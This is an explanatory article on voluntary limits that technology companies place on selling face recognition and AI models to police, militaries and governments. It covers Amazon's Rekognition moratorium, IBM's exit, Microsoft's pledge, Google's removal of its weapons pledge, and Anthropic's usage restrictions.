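# Voluntary pauses and refusals by technology companies in selling AI to police, militaries and governments

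## What a vendor moratorium is

On 10 June 2020, Amazon barred police from using Rekognition, its face recognition software, for one year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company wrote that it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules for the technology.

A vendor moratorium is a company's voluntary decision, made for a stated reason, to stop selling a capability to a class of customers for a set time or until a condition is met. Technology companies have imposed moratoriums on police departments, armed forces and firms under foreign control. The early ones mostly covered face recognition, and later ones covered the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents.

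The definition has five parts: a seller, a capability, a class of customers, a reason, and a date or condition for ending. The capability is often narrower than the product. Amazon's moratorium covers only the Rekognition feature that compares one face with another. Rekognition also analyses images and video in ways unrelated to faces, as an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly. The class of customers can also have exceptions. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, reported that anti-trafficking groups, including one that works with law enforcement, kept their access.

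A moratorium can be set to end on a date, as Amazon's was, or after an event. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in the same week that his company would not sell face recognition to police until the United States had a national law on it, according to Michigan Public (2020). Amazon extended its pause "indefinitely" in 2021, according to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, still use the word "moratorium" but give no date. A refusal with neither a date nor a condition is closer to a standing policy, even if the company calls it a moratorium.

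### Neighbouring kinds of limit

Under a usage restriction, the customer may buy the product but may not use it for specified purposes. The AWS terms contain several such restrictions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. An agency may not conduct sustained surveillance of a particular person without an independent review, such as a court order, unless someone faces death or serious harm. It must also tell the public that it uses the technology.

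In a market exit, a company stops selling the product to everyone. IBM did this with general-purpose face recognition two days before Amazon's announcement. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported that the company would stop marketing, selling and updating the software but would support existing clients as needed, so an exit can leave some customers with a working product.

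Unlike a moratorium, which lets anyone outside the excluded class buy, vetted access requires the developer to check and approve each buyer first. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the rules for using its Claude AI models, describes such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which approved applicants get Claude with adjusted safeguards.

Governments impose the remaining limits. An export control requires a licence before a company may send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, companies or countries. A statutory ban usually restricts the buyer, forbidding an agency to use a technology at all or in some settings. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports, for example, that Oregon and New Hampshire ban face recognition with police body cameras,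 and that Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for some uses, such as continuous surveillance.

These distinctions matter because they determine who can end each limit. Amazon can end its moratorium by editing a web page. IBM can reverse its exit, though it would first have to update a neglected product. A customer can negotiate away a usage restriction, or ignore it where the vendor cannot see what the customer does. Only the government that issued an export control or a sanction can lift it, and a statutory ban lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. A statute also applies whichever supplier the agency uses, while a vendor's refusal binds only that vendor. Microsoft's pledge seems to let Congress decide when it ends, but only for as long as Microsoft chooses to honour it.

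A lawsuit in Britain shows how a vendor moratorium differs from a law. Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleges that the company sold Rekognition to British law enforcement despite its moratorium, and indirectly sold face recognition services to Russia in violation of US trade law. Amazon says it has kept the moratorium, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Amazon adopted the moratorium voluntarily and could have withdrawn it, but had no power to waive US trade law.

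### Borderline cases

Google's cloud division never sold general-purpose face recognition. In December 2018 it announced that it would not do so "before working through important technology and policy questions", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google's Cloud Unit Won't Sell a Type of Facial Recognition Tech*. The news site 9to5Google said Google had left this gap in its range deliberately. Google gave a reason and a loose condition for ending the restriction, but it did not single out a class of customers or withdraw a product already in use. It therefore withheld a product rather than declaring a moratorium. The difference matters in practice because Google had no police accounts to close and no existing users to monitor.

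Microsoft is a less clear case than it first appears, since Smith also said that the company had not been selling face recognition to police. Its refusal still seems to count as a moratorium, because Microsoft had a face recognition product on the market and refused to sell it to police until a stated event occurred. But a company with no police customers gives up only future sales when it refuses to sell to police, so its refusal is weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice.

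A company imposes a usage restriction when it sells to a customer but forbids certain uses. Anthropic did this with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* reported that the department's contracts with the company could not cover mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Such a restriction can still lead to a complete break if the customer refuses to sign.

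IBM is the hardest of these cases because its ethical reason may have hidden a commercial one. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company opposed the use of face recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling. But Reuters' *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform* (2020) cited a CNBC report that the business brought in no significant revenue. The product also had a known weakness, since research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, cited by Consumer Reports, had found an error rate of almost 35 percent on darker-skinned women and under 1 percent on lighter-skinned men. However, The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020) quoted a person familiar with the decision who attributed it to more than two years of criticism from human rights and privacy advocates.

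Both accounts can be true, since a company gives in to criticism more easily when the product earns little. The definition requires only a stated reason, because outsiders can check a company's terms and sales much more easily than its motives. IBM's decision still falls outside the definition because it applied to every customer, which made it a market exit.

IBM's exit was also narrower than the headlines implied. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that would later match faces for immigration officials and police. IBM told Wilding that this was consistent with its 2020 letter, which had given up only "general purpose" face recognition, and that the platform could not take in video and so could not pick faces out of a crowd. This defence fits the letter's wording better than it fits IBM's statement of September 2020. The Home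 Office platform is a system that searches one face against many, and IBM had said that systems of this type were the most likely to serve mass surveillance or racial profiling.

### How face recognition compares a photograph with a database

A police search usually starts with a photograph of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. The software detects whether the image contains a face, then converts the face's features into a template, a mathematical representation that is in practice a long list of numbers. It compares this template with those of known faces and gives each pair a similarity score. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes two uses of this comparison. One-to-one matching checks whether a face belongs to a particular person, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many matching, the kind investigators mostly use, searches a whole database.

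A search returns a ranked list of faces, not a name. Amazon's developer documentation, *SearchFacesByImage*, describes a response that lists the matching faces with the highest similarity score first. The user chooses a threshold, and the system leaves out faces that score below it. Raising the threshold returns fewer wrong faces but misses more right ones. A larger database also produces more wrong matches. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in every 100,000, a search of a million mug shots would return about ten wrong people on average, whether or not the right person was in the database.

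Amazon and its critics had argued about this setting before the pause. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, and the software matched 28 of them to mug shots. According to Vanian, Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold too low. That may well explain the errors, but customers choose the threshold, so they could produce similar errors. A single threshold can also affect groups differently. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 study, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, in which 99 percent of the 158 systems tested produced higher similarity scores for lighter-skinned participants.

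For these reasons, the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security advise police to use search results only as an investigative lead, never as the sole basis for identifying someone or for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

Two related functions are often also called facial recognition. Face detection only finds faces, for instance to count the people in a room. Facial analysis estimates traits such as age or sex without identifying anyone. Amazon's refusal covers only "face comparison", so it leaves both functions on sale.

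### How cloud services and hosted models reach a customer

Rekognition and Claude are hosted services, which means they run on servers that the vendor or a cloud partner operates. The customer sends an image or text and receives a result, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. When the vendor sells directly, it knows who holds the account and can close it. This is a technical control, which the vendor can enforce itself, whereas a contractual limit depends on the customer keeping a promise.

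Many customers buy through an intermediary instead. Anthropic offers its models in the AWS marketplaces that meet government security standards, according to *Expanding access to Claude for government*, and has also sold them through Google's cloud. In its terms for sales through Google, Anthropic (2024) required customers to follow its acceptable use policy and to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own users did the same. Anthropic received data about usage, such as its volume, but not the customer's content, so a developer in this position can't see what a customer is doing with its models.

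A customer can also get the product as part of something another company sells. The defence contractor Palantir, for example, has supplied Claude to US agencies as part of its own software. The original vendor may then have no contract with the final user. Under the AWS terms for ExpressLink, software that AWS's partners build into hardware modules, AWS is not a party to the agreement between the partner and the buyer. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement, so the developer cannot cut off a user by closing an account.

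### What a usage policy is

A usage policy lists what a vendor's customers may not do with its product, and it is binding because the contract refers to it. Anthropic's policy applies to people who use its apps, businesses that build on its models, customers who get access through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of other companies' products that contain Claude. It does not categorically prohibit use by any industry, but it forbids face recognition, predictive policing and decisions about whom to investigate or arrest. A police department can therefore be a customer, but it may not use Claude for much of what is distinctive about police work. Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user.

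Vendors differ considerably in what they forbid. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI developers' terms as of November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had provisions against developing weapons and against surveillance and law enforcement uses. Google, DeepSeek and xAI had no such categories, although Google had one clause on tracking people without their consent. The comparison covers the companies' written terms, which may differ from what they enforce.

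Small differences in wording can determine what a policy prohibits. OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* pointed out that this might still permit legal monitoring. A government agency can often supply its own legal authority for surveillance, so such a ban may restrict it very little.

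The vendor can also change the policy, for everyone or for one customer. In its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic rewrote its language on law enforcement, which had included exceptions for back-office tools and analytical applications. It has separately given selected government agencies contractual exceptions that allow foreign intelligence analysis, but kept its other restrictions, including those on weapons. So the public policy does not reliably show what a particular government customer has agreed to.

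### The main cases

| Company | Year | Capability | Customer | Form of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018 | AI for weapons | Armed forces | Public pledge not to build it |
| Google | 2018 | General-purpose face recognition | All cloud customers | Withheld product |
| IBM | 2020 | General-purpose face recognition | All customers | Market exit |
| Amazon | 2020 | Face comparison in Rekognition | Police departments, for criminal investigations | Vendor moratorium: one year, then indefinite |
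| Microsoft | 2020 | Face recognition | US police departments | Vendor moratorium until a national law |
| OpenAI | Until 2024 | Language models | Armed forces | Usage restriction |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Cloud and AI services | An Israeli military unit | Technical control: services disabled |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Claude models | Firms under Chinese control | Refusal to sell, with no end date |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Claude models | US Department of War | Usage restriction on two purposes |
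| Anthropic | 2026 | Claude with adjusted safeguards | Approved applicants | Vetted access |

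## Which products and which customers a pause covers

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on face recognition within four days of one another in June 2020. Each company gave up something different, but many people took the announcements for a single decision. EDRi (2020), a coalition of 44 European digital rights organisations, wrote to IBM that it was pleased to see the other two "follow suit". The scope of a refusal is the set of product features, customers, purposes and places that it covers. A company can keep to a narrow refusal and still sell much of what the public believes it has stopped selling.

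### The three announcements

IBM went first. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement*. One sentence dealt with sales: "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", as quoted in Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development*. Krishna also condemned the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and CRN's *Arvind Krishna* reported that he wanted "a national dialogue" on whether and how American police should use face recognition. Neither of these statements specified what IBM would refuse to sell.

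Readers disagreed about how much the sentence on sales covered. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center took it to mean that IBM had halted all face recognition development, while Biometric Update wrote that the company was "mostly" leaving the business.

Amazon's two-paragraph post of 10 June announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its "facial recognition technology", but did not define the police or the technology, or name a country. Amazon said that Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics could keep using Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children. Marinus supplies law enforcement with tools against trafficking, as Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police* pointed out, so this exception indirectly served the police. Courthouse News reported that Amazon did not answer when asked whether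 the ban covered federal agencies.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the company's refusal in a video interview with the Washington Post on 11 June. Microsoft would not sell facial recognition software to "police departments in the U.S." until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights", according to Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Smith was more specific than Amazon about location, but he too did not mention federal agencies. Biometric Update's *Microsoft joins the crowd in declining to sell facial biometrics* observed that his wording seemed to leave them as possible customers. For other sales, Smith promised only "additional review factors", as Government Technology reported.

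Amazon appears twice in the table below because it published a second, narrower version of its moratorium about two weeks after the first.

| Statement | Product | Customers | Purposes | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's letter, 8 June | "General purpose" face recognition and analysis software | All | All | Not stated |
| Amazon's post, 10 June | Amazon's "facial recognition technology" | Police | All | Not stated |
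| Microsoft's statement, 11 June | Face recognition | Police departments | All | United States |
| Amazon's service terms, by 26 June | Rekognition's face comparison feature | Police departments | Criminal investigations, but not searches for missing persons | Not stated |

### Amazon's police business before the pause

Amazon had police customers to lose. It had sold Rekognition to police in Oregon and Florida since at least November 2016 and marketed it hard to others, according to Privacy SOS, a blog run by the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amazon told officers in its advertising that they could "track persons of interest from a collection of tens of millions of faces".

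The first of these customers was the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon. According to the Sun Journal, the office said in 2019 that it had run more than 1,000 searches in the previous year, some with pictures from shop cameras and Facebook profiles. The police in Orlando, Florida, also tested the software but let their contract lapse in June 2018 after civil liberties groups and some Amazon investors objected, according to Detrick (2018), in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*. The FBI began a trial in 2018, using Rekognition to match faces in surveillance video. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* cited a 2019 NextGov report on the trial.

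Amazon defended these sales for two years. In June 2018 its general manager for artificial intelligence wrote that the company remained "excited" about public sector and law enforcement uses, in a post reproduced in part in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon general manager of artificial intelligence highlights positive uses of Rekognition* (2018). Later that year the ACLU tested Rekognition on members of Congress and pointed out that those it wrongly matched were "disproportionately people of color". A coalition of 70 organisations asked Amazon to stop selling to the police, as did some shareholders and eventually some employees, Privacy SOS reported, but the company continued the sales.

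In 2019 a group of researchers made the same request, this time citing a study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. The study found that Rekognition misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The moratorium that Amazon later wrote into its terms does not cover facial analysis, which includes guessing gender, so Amazon can still sell the function the study tested.

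In early 2020 Amazon still planned to keep its police customers and set rules for them. It consulted law enforcement agencies and civil society groups and rewrote its legal terms to require certain practices and disclosures from police, according to its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders. Those rules are still in the AWS terms, alongside the moratorium.

### How the wording narrowed

The second version appeared quietly in the AWS service terms. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms from the weeks after the announcement. A copy from 24 June 2020 does not mention the moratorium, but copies from 26 June onwards limit it to criminal investigations.

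Amazon has since treated this version as the only one. When reporters asked in 2024 whether it had loosened the pause, a spokesperson said that in June 2020 the company had imposed a moratorium on police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". The archived copies partly support the denial, since the narrow wording appeared only about two weeks after the post. But newspapers around the world had repeated the broad wording from Amazon's public announcement, while the narrow wording was in a contract that few people other than customers' lawyers would read.

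As a result, even well-informed observers kept describing the pause in its broad form. On 18 May 2021, three weeks before the one-year pause was due to end, Amazon said it would extend it. ACLU (2021) welcomed an indefinite moratorium on "sales of face recognition technology to law enforcement", although the terms had been narrower for almost eleven months. The Sun Journal called it a "global ban on police use". AP reported that Amazon gave no reason for the extension and no new end date. Amazon's 2022 proxy statement did use the narrow wording.

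The AWS terms of 11 May 2026 still include the moratorium clause, which covers use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations" but exempts efforts to find or identify missing people. AWS revised the terms again on 20 August 2026, changing only the date and a sentence about generative AI, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The clause therefore very probably still stands in late 2026.

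### What counts as face comparison

Each phrase in the clause excludes something, beginning with the name of the feature, face comparison. The moratorium probably still covers checking an unknown face against a database of mug shots, which was the main thing police did with the product. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* list "Face Comparison" and "Face Search" separately, and such a check is a face search, so a very literal reader could argue that the moratorium misses it. But in the same terms that contain the clause, AWS describes face comparison as detecting similarities between faces in different images, which includes searching a database. A moratorium that left out such searches would also have changed almost nothing for customers like Washington County.

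The clause clearly does not cover some other functions. In the same FAQs, AWS describes software that follows people through a video "even when their faces are not visible". A detective who uses it to trace a suspect's movements through footage is not comparing faces, so the clause does not forbid this use. The clause also applies only to Rekognition. If a police department used another AI model on Amazon's cloud to compare faces, any restriction would have to come from Amazon's other policies or from the model's developer.

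### The FBI and Project Tyr

In January 2024 the Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was starting a project using Rekognition, called Project Tyr. The FBI had bought the software ready-made from a third party and, according to the department's public inventory of AI systems, planned to customise it to "review and identify items containing nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images and video. The inventory entry does not mention face recognition.

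FedScoop, which found the entry, asked the Department of Justice and Amazon whether the FBI could use Rekognition's face functions. The department replied with a general statement about its new board for emerging technologies. Amazon replied a day later, pointing to Rekognition's other features, and said nothing in the disclosure "indicates the FBI is violating the moratorium in any way". Computer Weekly then asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the face functions, and whether local police could use them through the FBI. Amazon's spokesperson repeated the statement and pointed to the terms of service.

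Campaigners' conclusion that Amazon had broken its promise goes further than the evidence. S.T.O.P. (2024), a privacy group in New York, condemned the company for selling face recognition to the FBI. But Rekognition uses one type of request to label objects such as guns and another to detect faces, and a customer needs separate permission for each. A project that looks for weapons in seized photographs can use only the first type, and would have been allowed even under the broad post of 10 June, which concerned only face recognition. The inventory's phrase "other identifying information" might include faces, and nobody at the FBI or Amazon has explained it.

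It is harder to say whether the FBI is a "police department", because AWS does not define that phrase. AWS defines a "Law Enforcement Agency" as a government body whose main work is "criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution", and it sets conditions for such agencies when they use face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must independently examine the evidence before the agency acts on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties. Amazon drafted these rules in early 2020. The same document therefore bans police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations but lets law enforcement agencies use it under these conditions.

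There are two ways to reconcile the clauses. The two phrases may mean the same thing, in which case the conditions predate the pause and will apply again only if Amazon lifts it. Or the phrases may differ, in which case agencies that are not police departments can compare suspects' faces today if they meet the conditions. Lawyers usually assume that different words in one contract have different meanings, which favours the second reading. Taken literally, though, that reading would also exempt the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which is not a police department in name, and Amazon is very unlikely to have meant to exempt its first police customer.

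Amazon's reply to FedScoop fits either reading, because an agency wouldn't violate the moratorium if it weren't covered or if it used only object labels. Amazon has not said which reading is correct, although reporters have given it at least three chances to do so since June 2020.

### Missing persons

Amazon's original post exempted three named organisations, none of them a police force. The terms instead exempt the search for missing persons, regardless of who conducts it, so a police department may keep a Rekognition account, load it with photographs and compare faces for that purpose.

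The exception for finding missing children is sensible, and the police usually run these searches. But its limits are hard to enforce. If detectives come to suspect that a missing child was abducted, the search becomes part of a criminal investigation. The wording of the exception suggests that they may still compare the child's face with images from the case. Comparing the suspected kidnapper's face seems to be forbidden, even though the software, the account and perhaps the photograph would be the same.

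Amazon's post mentioned trafficking victims, but its terms mention only missing persons, and many trafficking victims have never been reported missing. An intermediary such as Marinus can presumably still search for these victims because it is not a police department. If it gives the results to detectives, the detectives benefit from face comparison in a criminal investigation without using Rekognition themselves.

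### Police outside the United States and the Forrest case

Smith limited Microsoft's refusal to the United States. Amazon named no country in its post or in the moratorium clause, and its executives say they have kept to the moratorium with law enforcement agencies worldwide, according to Biometric Update. The moratorium should therefore cover a British police force that uses Rekognition to match a suspect's face, even though Amazon presented the pause as time for the US Congress to write rules.

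Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS in Britain, alleges that British police used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, despite the pause. According to documents from his case, the Police National Database had run it across millions of mug shots, and police body cameras and a young offenders' institute used it too. Biometric Update, which received the documents, had not verified them, and cautioned that some passages seemed to be based on the assumption that any AWS customer was also a Rekognition customer. Amazon's clause forbids matching suspects in a police database, but it would not cover a young offenders' institute, which is a kind of prison.

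The claim about police had another source besides Forrest. The Financial Times reported that British police had kept and used Rekognition after the pause began, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon firm*. *Amazon firm* added that Amazon had never publicly promised to close existing police accounts. That is not a fair defence, because Amazon's post and terms both announced a moratorium on police "use", which includes searches made with existing accounts, rather than a pause on new sales alone.

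Amazon's first response to Forrest stressed that a voluntary moratorium creates no legal obligation. A spokesman later denied outright that the company had breached it.

No court has decided who was right. Amazon dismissed Forrest in 2023 for what it called gross misconduct. Forrest brought claims for unfair dismissal, disability discrimination and punishment for whistleblowing. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr C Forrest v Amazon Web Services EMEASARL UK Branch* (2024) records that in June 2024 a judge refused requests from each side to throw out the other's case. When the hearing opened in February 2025, the main allegation was instead that Amazon had sold Rekognition to VisionLabs, a company owned by a Russian telecommunications group, according to Morning Star's *Amazon sacked GMB whistleblower*. Amazon denied this and said it had no record of such a sale.

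In November 2025 a tribunal dismissed a whistleblowing claim by a former senior account manager at AWS, according to *Amazon Web Services Manager Loses Whistleblowing Claim* (Beaver, 2025). The manager was very probably Forrest, who had held that job and brought such a claim. The tribunal had to decide whether the company had forced the manager out for raising a conflict of interest in its handling of a separate employment dispute. It did not need to establish which police forces had used Rekognition, and Forrest accepted that selling to British police was legal. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether Amazon kept its moratorium in Britain, and the Financial Times' report remains the better evidence that it did not fully do so.

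### IBM's "general purpose"

Krishna's letter did not define "general purpose". The most natural meaning is off-the-shelf software that customers can apply as they like. Under that reading, the promise does not cover a system that IBM designs for one customer and one task. Governments often commission their largest biometric systems this way, so the promise would not cover the kind of contract that matters most to a police force or an immigration service.

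IBM's 2023 agreement to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office is such a contract, and IBM relied on the phrase to defend it. If Krishna had written, without the qualifier, that IBM no longer offered face recognition, the company could not have taken the work without openly reversing itself. IBM may not have chosen the words in 2020 with future contracts in mind. Companies qualify public statements out of habit, and IBM may have been describing the products it was about to withdraw. But few readers in June 2020 would have guessed that the letter still allowed IBM to build a system that matches faces for the police.

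Krishna's condemnation of mass surveillance is too vague to serve as a second limit that would also cover custom systems. His letter does not define mass surveillance, so it is unclear whether a platform like the Home Office's counts as a tool for it.

### Microsoft's promise and a newer product

Smith named a technology and a customer but no product, so his promise was more likely to still apply when Microsoft's products changed. Microsoft has since added generative AI through a service called Azure OpenAI, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Some of these models accept images as well as text. Nobody markets them as face recognition software, but a customer could try to use one to identify someone in a photograph.

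By mid-2024 Microsoft had barred US police from using the service for face recognition, Biometric Update reported. The rule covered the same customer and country as Microsoft's 2020 promise, but applied to a product that did not exist then. It also restricted only how police could use the product, whereas in 2020 Microsoft had refused to sell face recognition to police departments at all. A usage restriction is probably unavoidable with a general model, because the same system that might compare two faces can also summarise a witness statement, and Microsoft could not remove just one of those abilities by no longer selling a feature.

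The new rule did not resolve the old uncertainty about federal agencies. An FBI field office and a city police department may investigate the same robbery, and Smith's words clearly cover Microsoft's dealings with the police department but may not cover its dealings with the FBI.

### Whether a narrow scope is evasive

Critics of the narrow wording mainly object that the company alone decides what it means. Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told FedScoop that companies like Amazon "can decide the barriers of what their word means". Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, argued that supplying Rekognition to the Department of Justice at all would raise the question of whether Amazon had "engaged in deception". On this view, Amazon got credit for a broad refusal in June 2020, when protests over the police killing of George Floyd had put it under great pressure, but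 has had to keep only a narrow one.

The clause also leaves out large customers. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (February 2026) reported on a shareholder proposal from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies. The proposal asked Amazon's board to disclose "instances of misalignment" between the company's policies on responsible AI and its sales to the US Department of Homeland Security and Israel's military. Amazon planned to keep it from a vote. The moratorium gives these shareholders little support, because Israel's military is not a police department and Homeland Security is a doubtful case at best.

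Amazon argues that a broader refusal would do harm. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* quotes Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS, as saying that face recognition had already reunited hundreds of missing children with their parents and saved hundreds of trafficking victims. He gave no source for the figures, but the argument does not depend on them. If Amazon had cut off police from Rekognition altogether, they could not have used it to search for a lost child or to sort thousands of seized images for pictures of weapons, and the second use carries little of the risk that led to the pause. The ACLU had shown that the software could match an innocent person to a mug shot, and the clause targets that danger fairly accurately.

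This defence works well for the missing-persons exception and for object labels. It also lends some support to precise wording in general, since customers can tell more easily what a narrow clause forbids, and outsiders can tell more easily when someone has broken it. But it doesn't explain why Amazon announced one scope and contracted for another. Nor does it explain why Amazon has left unclear since the first day whether the pause covers federal agencies, because saying whether the FBI counts as police would not make missing children harder to find.

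## How long pauses last and what ends them

Amazon said its pause would last one year, and it has now lasted more than six. Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons had no end date, and the company deleted it after less than seven years. A company's first statement about duration is therefore a poor guide to how long its refusal will last. The statement has more effect on whether outsiders can tell when the refusal is over.

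### Four kinds of ending

The end of a pause is easiest to check when the company has set a date for it, because reporters and campaigners know when to ask what happens next. Amazon had to answer that question as its one-year pause was ending, but it extended the pause without setting a new end date, so it has not faced another deadline.

A company's stated condition for ending a pause can be open to interpretation. Microsoft said it would wait for a national law "grounded in human rights". Anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law on face recognition, but Microsoft would decide whether that law met its condition.

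Only the company can say when an open-ended pause is over, because it has made no commitment that an outsider could measure. The company may also resume the work in stages, from laboratory research to a trial and then to sales, and people can reasonably disagree about which stage ends the pause.

In a quiet removal, the company deletes or rewrites its policy without telling readers what it removed. The removal has an exact date, but only someone who compares the old and new versions will notice it. The company's practice may change on a different date, because it can start the forbidden work before it deletes the rule or keep refusing that work afterwards.

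### Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledge

Google wrote software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The software labelled objects in the images as cars, buildings or people. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's legal analysis of how the Pentagon buys AI, notes that such labels can help human operators choose targets for drone strikes.

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". An executive, Diane Greene, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that once Google had delivered the software, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks.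 Dozens of employees resigned in May (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

Google did not cancel the contract, and Trope argues that it probably had no right to. Defence contracts usually oblige the supplier to keep working during a dispute. Stopping work would also have damaged the performance record that agencies consult when awarding later contracts. The Maven contract is not public, so this is an inference from the usual rules. Google instead announced that it would not renew the contract, about a week before it published its AI principles on 7 June, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported.

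Google's principles listed four "applications we will not pursue": weapons meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technology whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and technology likely to cause overall harm. Google allowed itself to proceed with the last kind if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but made no such exception for weapons or surveillance.

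Google's principles were less strict than its staff had asked for. The company said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles might not even have ruled out Maven, since Google could have argued that the main purpose of labelling drone footage is to understand it and that any injury comes later.

Google took on a good deal of military work under these principles. According to Trope, over the next three years it won contracts to detect corrosion on Navy ships, support aircraft maintenance for the Air Force and supply cloud security to a Pentagon innovation unit, as well as part of a large CIA cloud contract. But in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the company's AI laboratory, says the principles made Google drop a bid for a $10 billion contract in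 2018.

### How Google removed the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles with a new set that had no list of forbidden applications. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) used screenshots to show what the principles page had contained. Asked for comment, a Google spokesperson sent a blog post that the company had published the same day.

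In that post, *Responsible AI*, Google gave several reasons for updating its principles. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and standards bodies had published frameworks since 2018. Google also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

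Google announced its new principles in a post that did not mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to work out what it had removed. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Google that the closest the post came to mentioning them was a promise to "pursue AI responsibly".

Under its new principles, Google assesses every project, including weapons projects, by "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks", a test it previously used for only one category. It also considers whether a project needs custom development or relies on widely available general-purpose technology. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

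Google's point about general-purpose technology has some merit. A ban on building weapons is easier to apply to a targeting system than to a language model that can draft both training manuals and strike plans. But this is a reason to rewrite the ban for language models, and Google could have kept a complete ban on custom weapons work while it did so.

### The 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

Google's military work grew in steps. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel. It ran on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. On 27 April it amended its existing contract to allow classified work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

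The amendment contains an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a product for any legal purpose, even one the vendor's own policy forbids. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives the wording as "any lawful government purpose". The contract also states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), experts said this language imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, interpreted the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants.

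Google publicly defended its deal with the Pentagon by saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI laboratories and cloud companies that support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

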